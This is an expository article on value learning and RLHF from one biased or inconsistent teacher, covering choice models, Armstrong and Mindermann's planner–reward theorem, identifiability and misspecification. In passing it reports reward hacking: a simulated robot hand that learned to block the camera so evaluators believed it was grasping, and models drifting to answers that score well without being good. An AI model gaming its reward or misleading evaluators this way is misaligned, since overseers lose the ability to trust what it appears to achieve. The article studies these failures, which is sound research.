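# Value learning from a single human teacher whose feedback is biased or inconsistent

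## How a machine infers what a person wants

In value learning, a machine tries to work out what a person wants from evidence such as her choices, ratings, demonstrations and typed corrections. In the older approach, a programmer writes the goal down, but for many tasks nobody knows how to do this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. A designer can write a formula over the robot's sensor readings that roughly describes a scrambled egg, but a robot that maximises the formula will often fail to do what the designer intended.

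Learning from a person, called the teacher, avoids that difficulty but introduces another. People misclick, believe false things, play favourites and change their minds, and a machine that treats everything the teacher does as evidence of what she wants will learn from all of that too.

A manager has more job applications than she can read. She wants a software assistant to draw up shortlists, and she teaches it by marking which of two applicants she would rather interview, for many pairs of applicants. She favours graduates of her own university, and she chooses differently late in the day than in the morning. Two colleagues read the same files and disagree with her.

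The assistant needs a policy, a rule for what an agent does in each situation. Here, the policy determines which applicants to shortlist from any pile of files. The manager's wishes can be represented as a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome or action, so that one applicant might be worth 3 to her and another 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches by trial and error for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behaviour and infers the reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell derived three algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, and found that even then a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour.

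A reward function inferred from the manager's choices can score a file unlike any she has judged, whereas a copy of those choices gives little guidance. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same case for language models: a learner that has estimated the reward behind an expert's answers can depart from those answers and still serve the expert's apparent intent. Rohin Shah adds in *What is ambitious value learning?* that imitation can at best match human performance, while a machine that knew what people care about could pursue it more capably than they do. This second advantage depends on separating what the teacher cares about from how well she pursues it, so it suffers most when her feedback is faulty.

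### From choices to numbers

To get from the manager's marks to numbers, the learner needs an assumption about how numbers produce marks. Nearly all of the field starts from the same one. If applicant A is worth rA to the teacher and applicant B is worth rB, then

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(rA − rB))).

The number b measures the teacher's reliability. When b is zero, she chooses between the applicants at random. As b grows, she picks the better one more often, and in the limit she always does. Statisticians call the formula for pairs, with b fixed at 1, the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper. AI researchers call such a teacher Boltzmann-rational or noisily rational, and usually write b as the Greek letter beta. They extend the formula to any number of options by making the probability of each one proportional to exp(b × r). The Elo system in chess uses a closely related formula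 to estimate who will win from the gap between two players' ratings.

If b is 1 and A is worth 2 more than B, the manager should choose A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 88% of the time. The learner has to work backward from her choices to the gap in value. If the manager chooses A over B in 75% of repeated comparisons, her odds are 3 to 1, which implies a gap of ln 3, or about 1.10. The model also predicts her choices between pairs she has never seen. If she prefers A to B at 3 to 1 and B to C at 3 to 1, the gaps add up to 2.20, the odds multiply to 9 to 1, and she should choose A over C 90% of the time.

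Comparisons can reveal only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Adding 5 to every applicant's value changes no gap and therefore no choice. Comparisons also don't reveal the scale of those differences. A gap of 2 with b = 1 and a gap of 1 with b = 2 both give 88%, so a careless teacher with strong views and a careful teacher with mild ones can leave identical records. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that nobody can estimate b without a calibration task on which the true rewards are already known. The usual practice is to set b to 1 for everybody.

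Kaufmann and colleagues set out one derivation of this curve, which supposes that the value of each option shifts randomly at the moment of choice and that the teacher takes whichever option then looks best. If the shifts have a Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly this formula. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives another derivation. It starts with a person who does well enough on average without being perfect, and looks for the probability distribution that assumes nothing further about her (the one with maximum entropy). This is the Boltzmann distribution, and b is lower the further her average falls short of the best.

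Both are good reasons to start with this model if one knows nothing else about the teacher, but they aren't evidence that people actually choose this way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) grants that the model is useful but argues that inferring people's values accurately will take richer accounts of their limited rationality.

### Training on the numbers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to score well on a reward model, which is fitted to human judgements to predict how a teacher would judge an output. RLHF is similar enough to inverse reinforcement learning that *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reviews the whole field in those terms. The practical difference is that in RLHF the teacher mostly judges the machine's attempts and need not perform the task herself. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the method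 to 2011 work on learning from preferences, though the name came later.

Liu and colleagues describe the standard pipeline for language models in three stages. First, developers take a model already trained on a large body of text and fine-tune it on good answers that people have written. Second, they show people two of the model's answers to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and fit a reward model to these preferences. The reward model is typically a language model whose last layer has been replaced by one that outputs a single number, used as a score. Third, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the fine-tuned model to increase the score of its answers, minus a penalty that grows as the model moves further from its first-stage version. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is imperfect, and a language model that changes enough will produce answers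 that score well but are not good.

The manager's judgement enters in the middle stage, when training fits the reward model to her choices. Say she preferred A to B. If the reward model currently rates them equally, it gave her choice a probability of 50%, and the training procedure assigns a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of that probability, 0.69. Raising A's score to 2 above B's cuts the penalty to 0.13. If she had chosen B, the same gap would produce a penalty of 2.13. Over thousands of comparisons, training adjusts the scores to minimise the total penalty. Her only input to the penalty is which file she marked, so a choice she agonised over counts the same as a slip of the mouse.

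### The backflip experiment

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used one person's feedback to train a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward function. The robot began by moving at random. From time to time, the system showed the person two clips of the robot's movements, each a second or two long. The person marked the one that looked more like a backflip, called them equal, or declined to compare them. The system trained a reward model on these answers while training the robot on the rewards the model predicted. It trained several such models and showed the person the pairs of clips on which their predictions differed most.

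OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it from about 900 comparisons made by one human evaluator. The comparisons took less than an hour, during which the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice. The OpenAI team also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, and thought the result was less elegant.

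The backflip experiment was a favourable test of the method. Christiano and colleagues gave the feedback themselves, knowing what the algorithm needed, and almost anyone can recognise a backflip. The task had no true score, so the evidence of success is a video. On tasks that did have a score, the team measured the effect of human imperfection by comparing real people, mostly contractors, with a synthetic teacher that always preferred the clip with the higher score. On simulated robotics tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as the synthetic teacher's to equally efficient. On one task they did better, apparently because the contractors had instructions to prefer a robot that stood upright. On most of the Atari games, human answers did about as well or slightly worse, and the team listed labelling errors and inconsistency between contractors among the possible causes of the weaker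 results.

They also changed the choice model. Under the plain formula, a teacher's error rate falls towards zero as the gap widens, but real people sometimes hit the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. So they assumed that 10% of answers were random. This lowers the predicted agreement at a gap of 2 from 88% to about 84%, and limits it to 95% however wide the gap is.

Developers now buy human feedback from professional workforces. Gold (2026), in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, reported that Mercor, one of the companies that manage this work for the large AI laboratories, has tens of thousands of experts who grade answers against rubrics. Companies also collect thumbs-up marks and side-by-side choices from ordinary users, and judgements from other AI models. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the exact balance of human and AI judgements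 behind the latest models is unknown.

### Five ways to go wrong

Any one of those graders can have the same faults as the manager, and the faults are easier to tell apart in one person. The choice model represents all error with one number, b. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that a fixed b treats every departure from what the teacher values as uniform random noise. Such noise is only one of the manager's five possible faults.

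Some of the teacher's errors are random slips. She means to mark A and marks B, or her eye skips a line. Such errors fall in both directions, so they add noise but not bias, and they average out over more comparisons. A low b models them reasonably well, as does the 10% allowance for random error used by Christiano and colleagues.

A teacher's feedback can also be wrong because she holds a false belief. Suppose a hiring manager prefers applicants with a certain certificate because she thinks it takes two years of evening classes, when in fact the provider sells it after a weekend. Her goal of hiring well-trained staff is reasonable, but she will make the same mistake every time until somebody tells her about the certificate. In OpenAI's 2017 work, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to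 be grasping. The evaluators rewarded this because they believed it was a grasp. The team fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

The manager knows what a degree from her own university is worth. Suppose she would agree, if asked, that it should not count for more than an equal degree from elsewhere. Her choices still favor it. This is systematic bias, an error that goes in the same direction each time and so does not average out. If the bias is worth 1 on the reward scale, she picks the applicant from her university over an equally good one 73% of the time, and the reward model learns to score that university's graduates 1 higher. Ten thousand more comparisons would only make that estimate more precise. Horter and colleagues give a medical parallel, in which a physician sees asthma on a chart, anchors on it, and discounts later signs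 of heart failure.

Self-contradiction is a different problem, because the teacher's answers may not lean consistently in any direction. In the morning the manager prefers A, who is inventive, to B, who is dependable, but in the evening she prefers B. If she is 90% consistent within each half of the day and makes the same number of comparisons in each, the totals come out even and the best-fitting gap between the two rewards is zero. The reward model then represents her as indifferent, although she had a preference at both times. *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (Davey, 2018) gives the everyday example of people who at bedtime want to get up early and exercise, but in the morning want to stay under the covers. The manager might also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No assignment of numbers can reproduce that cycle, because rA would have to be greater than itself.

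Finally, the manager may have values that other people find objectionable. Suppose she prefers applicants without children because she wants staff who will stay late. She has thought about the policy, has her facts right, applies it consistently, and would defend it to anyone, though one of her colleagues thinks it unjust. She has made no mistake by the standard of her own aims, and the choice model fits her choices well. Somebody may have good reason to stop the assistant from acting on this preference, but doing so would overrule her rather than correct an error.

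These distinctions are clear here because the story tells us what the manager is thinking, but the learner sees only her marks. Her tendency to pick candidates from her own university is a bias if she would be embarrassed to discover how often she does it, and a value, perhaps one her colleagues dislike, if she believes that graduates ought to look after one another. Her marks could be identical in both cases. The same doubt arose with labellers in a later project. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that they tended to prefer longer summaries, that the models drifted to the maximum length allowed, and that people legitimately differ in how they trade brevity against coverage. Owain Evans, a researcher who has studied how people's biases mislead inverse reinforcement learning, gave Davey the example of someone who has promised to clean the house but goes to a party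 instead, which could show a bias or could mean that the person values living for the moment. To tell which, a learner would have to know how the person's values turn into behaviour, a process researchers call the planner, but it can observe only the behaviour.

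## Why behaviour alone does not settle what a person values

Even a complete record of the manager's behaviour might not let a learner tell her biases from her values. Paul Christiano, the backflip paper's first author, described an "easy goal inference problem" in which the learner has unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner has to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants, and Christiano considered even this problem wide open. The manager's table would contain her mark on every possible pair of files at every hour of the day, and her answer to every question anyone could ask her, including whether she thinks her old university should count.

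Christiano argues that machine learning normally judges a model by how well it predicts. By that standard, the best model of the manager shortlists exactly the people she would have shortlisted, favouritism included. For the assistant to choose better than she does, somebody has to specify which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to drop, and predictive accuracy doesn't show which are which. He therefore calls the model of her mistakes "the main affair", and he doubts that it is any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. Looking for the brain's true objective doesn't help either, because the most likely principled answer is "reproductive success", which has little to do with a good shortlist.

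Christiano makes an exception for narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people act almost rationally and a crude model of error will do. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe such a case, which they believe is the largest published real-world application of inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers estimated travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and used them to improve route quality by 16 to 24%. Christiano expects the approach to fail for designing a city or running a company, where the consequences of a decision spread beyond any simple domain. Hiring is probably somewhere in between.

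### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, gave the difficulty a mathematical form. They describe a person by a reward function R, which assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every situation, and a planner p. The planner takes a reward function as input and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality and all of her biases. Her policy π is what comes out:

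p(R) = π.

Any pair (p, R) that satisfies the equation is compatible with her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give the learner the whole policy π and a perfect model of the environment, so it can already predict every action and would gain nothing by watching longer. For simplicity, they let π specify a single action in each situation. The description of a situation can include the time of day, so a manager who reverses herself every evening still has one such policy.

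Suppose a manager marks an applicant from her own university as better than a slightly stronger one from elsewhere. She may value the first at 0.7 (0.2 for merit and 0.5 for loyalty) and the second at 0.4, with a planner that picks the higher number. Or she may value them at 0.2 and 0.4, on merit alone, with a planner that adds 0.5 to anyone from her university before it picks. Her marks can't show whether she values loyalty or is biased, because she would mark every pair of files the same way in either case.

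Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem generalises the example. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always returns the chosen policy. The theorem's other half is that for any planner and any policy it can produce, some reward function makes the planner produce that policy, which is true by the definition of "can produce".

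Even the complete table of the manager's behaviour excludes only certain combinations of reward and planner, and no reward function on its own. The probability of observing π given R is an average over all planners, each weighted by its prior probability, so a learner without those weights cannot calculate it. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as an instance of the philosopher David Hume's claim that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

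Three of the compatible pairs are so odd that Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate. One combines an indifferent planner, which returns π whatever its input, with a reward function that is zero everywhere. On this account, the manager wants nothing and marks files by rote. An assistant serving her supposed wishes could shortlist anybody, since all outcomes would be equally good.

Another pair combines a greedy planner, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever she actually did and 0 to everything else. On this account, all she wanted when comparing two files was to make exactly the mark she made, so she wanted the slip of the mouse and the evening reversal too. An assistant that learned this reward would copy her, including her faults.

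The last pair changes both signs. An anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function gives −1 to whatever the manager did. On this account, she always makes the choice she hates, so an assistant acting on her behalf would interview the people she rejected. All three accounts predict her next mark perfectly.

### What the ignorance could cost

Regret measures the value lost by following one policy instead of the best one. Write a for the assistant's policy, V(a, R) for the total reward it can expect if R is what the manager values, and V\*(R) for the most that any policy could expect. Then

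Reg(a, R) = V\*(R) − V(a, R).

Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound on this quantity from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, who studied agents whose reward readings might be wrong in any way at all:

max over R of Reg(a, R) ≥ ½ × max over a′ and R of Reg(a′, R).

Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half of the most that any policy could lose under any reward function.

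The proof compares a reward function with its reverse. Suppose the assistant makes ten decisions, each worth 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and gets seven right under some reward function. No observation of the manager can rule out the reverse function, which swaps right and wrong, so that the assistant gets three right. The best possible score is 10 under either function, so the assistant loses 3 under one and 7 under the other. The two losses always add up to 10, so the larger is at least 5. An assistant that tossed a coin would lose 5 on average under both functions, and no amount of studying the manager could guarantee a smaller loss.

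Everitt and colleagues illustrate the bound with a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the maximum reading. If any kind of corruption is possible, the robot cannot determine whether the false reading is the one from the shower or the one from baking cakes.

The bound is for the worst case over every conceivable reward function. It is not a forecast that a real assistant would lose half of what is at stake, since nobody thinks the mirror-image manager is as likely as the ordinary one. The result was also not very new. In the reviews NeurIPS published with the paper in 2018, one reviewer thought this part took little work beyond Everitt and colleagues' theorem, and found the novelty in what Armstrong and Mindermann proved about simplicity.

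### Watching the person in more situations

This problem is easily confused with an older ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers knew about that ambiguity long before they formalised planners, and they largely resolved it by gathering more varied behaviour.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two causes of this ambiguity. The first is that behaviour does not determine the zero point or scale of a reward function, which make no difference to what is optimal in any environment. The second is that the same behaviour can be optimal under two different reward functions in the one environment the learner has seen. If every experienced applicant is also well qualified, the learner cannot tell from a manager's marks which of the two she cares about, but it can tell from her marks for applicants who have only one.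 Amin and Singh proved that a learner free to choose the environments can remove this second kind of ambiguity with a small number of experiments, provided that the person behaves optimally in all of them.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, did the same for a person who is noisily rational and plans ahead. With n situations and k actions, her reward function has n × k numbers. Her choice probabilities provide only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because they must add up to 1 in each situation. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each situation, so the learner can't tell whether she took an action for its own sake or for where it would lead. They showed that observing her in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different rates of discounting the future, determines the reward function up to a constant.

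*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the same limit for a single environment. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that one expert in one environment is not enough, and that the learner needs either at least two experts in different enough environments or one expert in an environment that changes. Rawat and Rust report that economists independently ran into the same difficulty when they tried to infer preferences from sequences of choices.

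All these results assume a fixed planner, meaning a known way in which a person's values lead to actions. Rawat and Rust note that both fields assume people maximise expected reward, and the 2022 paper on multiple experts acknowledges that real humans do not follow its idealised model. Without a fixed planner, new environments only add more behaviour to the record, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to a record of any length, so the loyal manager and the biased one will make the same decisions however many more applicants they assess.

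Even when we know how a person plans, their behaviour can leave too much about their values undetermined if they plan as real people do. Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people discount the future at a constant rate, but behavioural scientists have found that a hyperbolic curve fits people better. Hyperbolic discounters give disproportionate weight to immediate rewards, which would explain why people plan at bedtime to exercise and then abandon the plan. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, proved that for people who do not discount at a constant rate, inverse reinforcement learning generally cannot recover enough of the reward function to identify the policy that would be best for them.

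Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider a user who chooses repeatedly among options, each with an unknown rate of success, and learns from results that she may misperceive. Suppose she mistakes 40% of failures for successes. An option that works half the time will then seem to her to work 70% of the time (0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5). Her actions will have the same probabilities as those of a user who sees results accurately and whose option really does work 70% of the time, so an observer who sees only the actions cannot tell which user it is. An observer who can also interfere with the environment may do better.

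Confirmation bias is different because the surer the user is of an option, the more of its failures she overlooks. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can expose this bias by making the chosen option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a biased user keeps choosing it. The same test reveals nothing about a user whose fixed error is to miss some successes, since she sees the forced failures as accurately as an unbiased user does. Even where the test works, the observer already knows the rule by which the user learns and chooses, and has already decided that misreading a result counts as a bias. The observer is choosing between two candidate planners, which is far easier than choosing among all possible planners.

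### Preferring the simplest explanation

The degenerate pairs look contrived, and scientists usually reject contrived explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is about a learner that does the same. They measure an object's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object.

Suppose the shortest program for the manager's policy is 1,000,000 bits long, and the instruction "apply this planner to this reward" takes 100 bits. No compatible pair can then have a program shorter than 999,900 bits, because adding the instruction would give a program for the policy shorter than 1,000,000 bits. The indifferent planner needs only the policy's program plus an instruction to ignore the reward, so with the zero reward it might come to 1,000,100 bits, at most 200 more than the simplest possible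 pair. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs also add only a little to the policy's program.

If (p, R) produces the manager's behaviour, so does (−p, −R), because the two minus signs cancel. Here −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite. One pair describes a manager who wants good staff and is fairly competent at choosing them, while the other describes a manager who wants bad staff and is equally incompetent at choosing them. Changing the signs of any pair alters the program's length by only a few bits, so the sensible version is not guaranteed to be shorter. "Maximise the reward" and "minimise the cost" take about the same amount of code, but an assistant that mistook the cost for the reward would do the reverse of what the manager wanted.

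Opposite rewards can explain the same action without assuming that the person is irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only four tens can beat, and Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She might want the money and infer from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. She might instead be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and infer from his manner that he has the tens. The two rewards are exact negatives in this hand, and calling is rational in both cases given what Alice believes.

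Penalising slow programs as well as long ones does not remove the problem. The indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy itself, and Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a shortcut that makes the greedy and anti-greedy planners nearly as fast. Limiting only the reward's complexity would favour the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, while limiting only the planner's would favour the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs but admit hybrids, such as a manager who marks by rote before noon and is infallible afterwards.

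These results hold for any programming language in which the conversions between policies and pairs are short. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is a single character, but Armstrong and Mindermann set such languages aside as unreasonable. The reviewer who questioned the novelty of the regret bound also complained that the submitted draft put no upper limit on the length of the conversions. The length matters because a learner that halves its confidence for every extra bit would favour one pair over another by about a million to one if it were 20 bits shorter. Such a learner could all but rule out a pair that is close to the simplest, and it would find the sensible pair if that pair were the shortest by a comfortable margin.

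Armstrong and Mindermann believe that a sensible pair is much longer than the degenerate ones, but they offer this as a conjecture, with mostly qualitative arguments. A proof would need a formal definition of a sensible pair, which would come close to solving the whole problem. Their first argument is that human bias is complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to include the size of every such effect in every situation. They also argue that calling something a mistake involves choices that behaviour does not determine. Americans and Indians explain the same conduct differently, and people change their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. Finally, they argue that thinkers have looked for a simple theory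 of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

### An objection from physics

All three arguments would apply equally well to physics, yet few people conclude that a preference for simplicity misleads physicists. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, by applying laws L to initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. This has the same form as p(R) = π and the same degenerate solutions. The initial conditions could be the entire history, with laws that do nothing, or the universe could begin empty, with one law that specifies everything that happens next. Both pairs are nearly as short as the shortest one. Physics is also intricate, its laws contain information about what would have happened in other circumstances, which the history alone does not, and physicists have not finished finding them.

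The objection includes the rival hypothesis that the sensible pair is the shortest way to generate the policy. Compressing the manager's table as far as possible might produce a program that contains something like her goals and biases. The indifferent planner has to contain a program for her policy, so it would contain those goals and biases too, plus an instruction to ignore its input, which would make it slightly longer than the sensible pair. The intricacy of human bias is not evidence against this hypothesis, because the degenerate pairs have to reproduce the same intricate behaviour.

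Armstrong and Mindermann's best defence is that the sensible pair contains a description, missing from the policy, of how far the manager falls short of her own values in each situation. If no short program can extract that description from the policy, the sensible pair must be longer than the policy. But if the sensible pair is itself the shortest program for the policy, a little extra code is enough to get the description from it, so the defence is circular. Nobody has found a short program that works out bias from behaviour, which is some evidence for the conjecture, but not strong evidence, because it has only recently been possible to search for one by machine.

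The comparison with physics also fails in other ways. Experimenters can set up new initial conditions and watch the same laws act on them, but nobody can give the manager a different reward function to see what her planner does with it, or even observe the one she has. Wrong answers also have different consequences in the two cases. Either degenerate account of the universe fits its history perfectly, and the indifferent planner likewise predicts the manager's marks perfectly. However, the assistant is going to maximise R, so it needs the correct division between planner and reward function. Two cancelling minus signs don't change a physical theory's predictions, but in a description of the manager they would lead the assistant to shortlist the people she would least like to hire.

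The objection removes most of the support for the conjecture but does not affect the theorem, the regret bound or the sign change. Nobody has shown whether a preference for simplicity would select the right account of the manager or a wrong one. We also have reason to doubt that the shortest program for her behaviour would divide neatly into a goal and a method of pursuing it. It might well have many parts, and people would then have to argue about which the assistant should serve and which it should improve on.

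### The assumptions people bring to one another

That argument would be about what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply them. For example, assuming that "she usually picks what she prefers" rules out the anti-greedy planner. A couple more assumptions would rule out the remaining degenerate pairs, but similar pairs such as the hybrid manager would remain, and ruling out each of those takes another assumption.

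The standard choice model assumes that all of a teacher's errors are random, so if she consistently favours her university, the model has to count that preference as one of her values. The same formula can also support opposite interpretations of her choices. If she prefers A to B in 75% of comparisons, AI researchers usually count the other 25% as errors. Rawat and Rust explain that economists instead assume she chose correctly every time, based on something the observer could not see.

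The manager's testimony does not remove the need for assumptions. If she says that she ought to stop favouring her university, that remark is one more piece of behaviour in the table. She might mean it, or she might say it because it sounds good. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, compares the second possibility to a dishonest politician's speech, which nobody should take literally. A learner that treats the remark as sincere is making a good assumption about her planner, but her behaviour does not require that assumption.

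Yet her colleagues can see that she plays favourites, and they agree about it. The theorem applies to them as much as to a machine, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share prior assumptions, beyond a preference for simple explanations, that they did not learn by observing each other. Armstrong later suggested that much of this is empathy, meaning that people project their own preferences and beliefs onto whomever they are trying to understand. This works reasonably well because human minds are similar enough, but a machine lacks these assumptions unless somebody supplies them.

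Armstrong wrote the later essay because readers kept misunderstanding the result as irrelevant or as a claim that nobody can know anything about what people want. He argued that the result's practical importance depends on how many normative assumptions a machine would need. In his optimistic scenario, the machine needs only a few labelled examples, such as a case of anchoring marked as a bias, or the statement that people are at least weakly rational. Once it has a rough idea of what a preference is, it can use what people have written about preferences, from psychology papers to novels, and begin to tell sincere reports from lies and exaggerations.

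In the pessimistic scenario, biases, tastes and moral feelings do not fall into separate categories. Armstrong argues that anchoring is formally very close to a taste, and less like racial bias or hindsight bias than the word "bias" suggests. The brain also reuses its parts, so moral feelings about purity draw on the machinery of disgust. A few labels would not be enough for a machine to tell these things apart. It would read a psychology paper and learn only that a human wrote it. Correcting its mistakes would help a little each time, but it would go wrong again wherever it had no labels. More intelligence would not help, just as it would not help a machine classify images if the labels it learned from were wrong.

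Language models train on the kind of writing Armstrong had in mind, and they can discuss anchoring fluently. This does not show which scenario is correct, because the two scenarios differ over cases that nobody has labelled, and people have labelled textbook biases like anchoring most thoroughly.

Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's essay, proposed using approval as a second source of evidence, since people sometimes disapprove of their own behaviour. If the manager reviewed a month of her own shortlists and objected to how many of her fellow graduates were on them, the conflict between her marks and her objection would suggest that the favouritism was a bias. Martin expected that a learner with evidence from both behaviour and approval would need fewer labels, though still some. This approach also requires assuming that her verdict on the shortlists is closer to her values than the marks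 that produced them.

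## What goes wrong when the learner misjudges the teacher's errors

The learner cannot tell from behaviour alone how the teacher errs, so it has to make an assumption, usually that she errs at random. If she doesn't, the learner's model is misspecified, and more data may only make the learner more confident in a wrong answer.

### A prejudice read as a preference

Suppose that by the manager's own standards applicant A is better than applicant B by 1 on the reward scale. If her errors were random and her reliability b were 1, she would pick A 73% of the time. But A has an accent she is prejudiced against, and she picks B in 80% of repeated comparisons. A learner that assumes random error looks for the gap that best explains this record:

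rA − rB = ln(0.2 / 0.8) ≈ −1.39.

The true gap is +1, so the estimate is off by 2.39 and has the wrong sign. After 100 comparisons, the learner's 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.88 to −0.90. After 10,000, it runs from −1.44 to −1.34. A learner that began with even odds between a gap of +1 and a gap of −1 would favour the wrong one by about 400 to 1 after only ten comparisons, if B won eight of them. This is a problem for an assistant that is supposed to defer when it is unsure, because it would be confident in the wrong answer.

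The assistant also does worse than the manager. Because of her prejudice, she picks A only one time in five and loses 0.8 per decision on average. The assistant shortlists whoever scores higher, which is B every time, so it loses 1 per decision. Copying her choices would have lost only 0.8, and tossing a coin 0.5.

The learner can't detect this error by checking how well its reward function fits, because a gap of −1.39 predicts the manager's 80% preference exactly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows why this holds generally. Under the standard model of noisy choice, every behaviour that gives each action a nonzero probability has a reward function that fits it. One such function sets each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability. For the manager, the rewards are ln 0.2 = −1.61 for A and ln 0.8 = −0.22 for B, which again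 differ by 1.39. Unlike a steady prejudice, a cycle in her preferences would fit badly across several pairs.

If the learner knew that the accent worked like a bonus of 2.39 for B, it could subtract the bonus and recover the true gap. The prejudice does damage because the learner doesn't know about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations consistent with this. They compare a learner that has the correct model of a simulated person's irrationality with one that always assumes noisy rationality, on randomly generated decision problems and a driving task. The wrong assumption hurt far more than the type of irrationality did. In one grid world, a person who looks at most four steps ahead heads for a nearby reward because she cannot see another one further off. A learner that thinks she saw both concludes that the near reward is not much smaller than the far one. The researchers could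 give the learner a correct model because they had invented the irrationality, but nobody has a correct model of the manager's.

### Misjudging only her reliability

Now suppose the manager has no prejudice and is more careful than the learner thinks. Her b is 2 and the learner assumes 1, so it infers a gap of 2 between A and B when the true gap is 1. It doubles every other gap as well, so the ranking of applicants and the shortlist stay the same. The learner also ranks gambles correctly, as long as it learned the value of everything at stake from the same kind of choices, because doubling the value of every outcome doubles every average.

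The scale of a learned reward starts to matter when the reward is combined with a number that was set separately. Suppose the assistant can invite A before her references arrive. There is a 70% chance that they are fine and the firm gains 1, and a 30% chance that they are not and the firm loses 3. The assistant learned the gain, but the firm's lawyers set the loss by hand. The average is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the assistant should wait. If it has doubled the gain to 2, the average becomes 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = +0.5, and it goes ahead. RLHF also uses a separately set number, the penalty for moving away from the first-stage model. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving that penalty, so the model will move further than its developers intended.

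Mixing kinds of feedback can even reverse the order of the learner's estimates. Suppose the manager marks pairs carefully, with b = 2, but types corrections in a hurry, with b = 0.5, and the learner assumes b = 1 for both. She values a professional qualification at 1.5, but the learner estimates this from her corrections and records 0.75. She values relevant experience at 1, but the learner estimates this from the pairs and records 2. The learner therefore concludes that she cares more about experience, only because it assumed the wrong values of b.

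### Which wrong assumptions are safe

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which wrong assumptions do no harm. They give the learner unlimited data. It assumes a planner p, while the teacher really has a different planner p′, and it settles on a reward function R̂ that would produce her behaviour if its assumption were true:

p(R̂) = p′(R),

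where R is what she really values. Skalse and Abate judge R̂ by a lenient standard and a strict one. The lenient standard asks that R̂ and R have the same best policies. The strict one asks that they put all policies, good and bad, in the same order. An assistant needs the strict one if the best policy might be unavailable, for instance because the best applicants have withdrawn, and it has to choose among the rest.

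Take a learner that assumes noisy rationality, and a teacher who gives every action some chance. The learner is sure to meet the lenient standard if and only if the teacher's likeliest action in every situation is the best one:

argmaxₐ π(a | s) = argmaxₐ Q(s, a).

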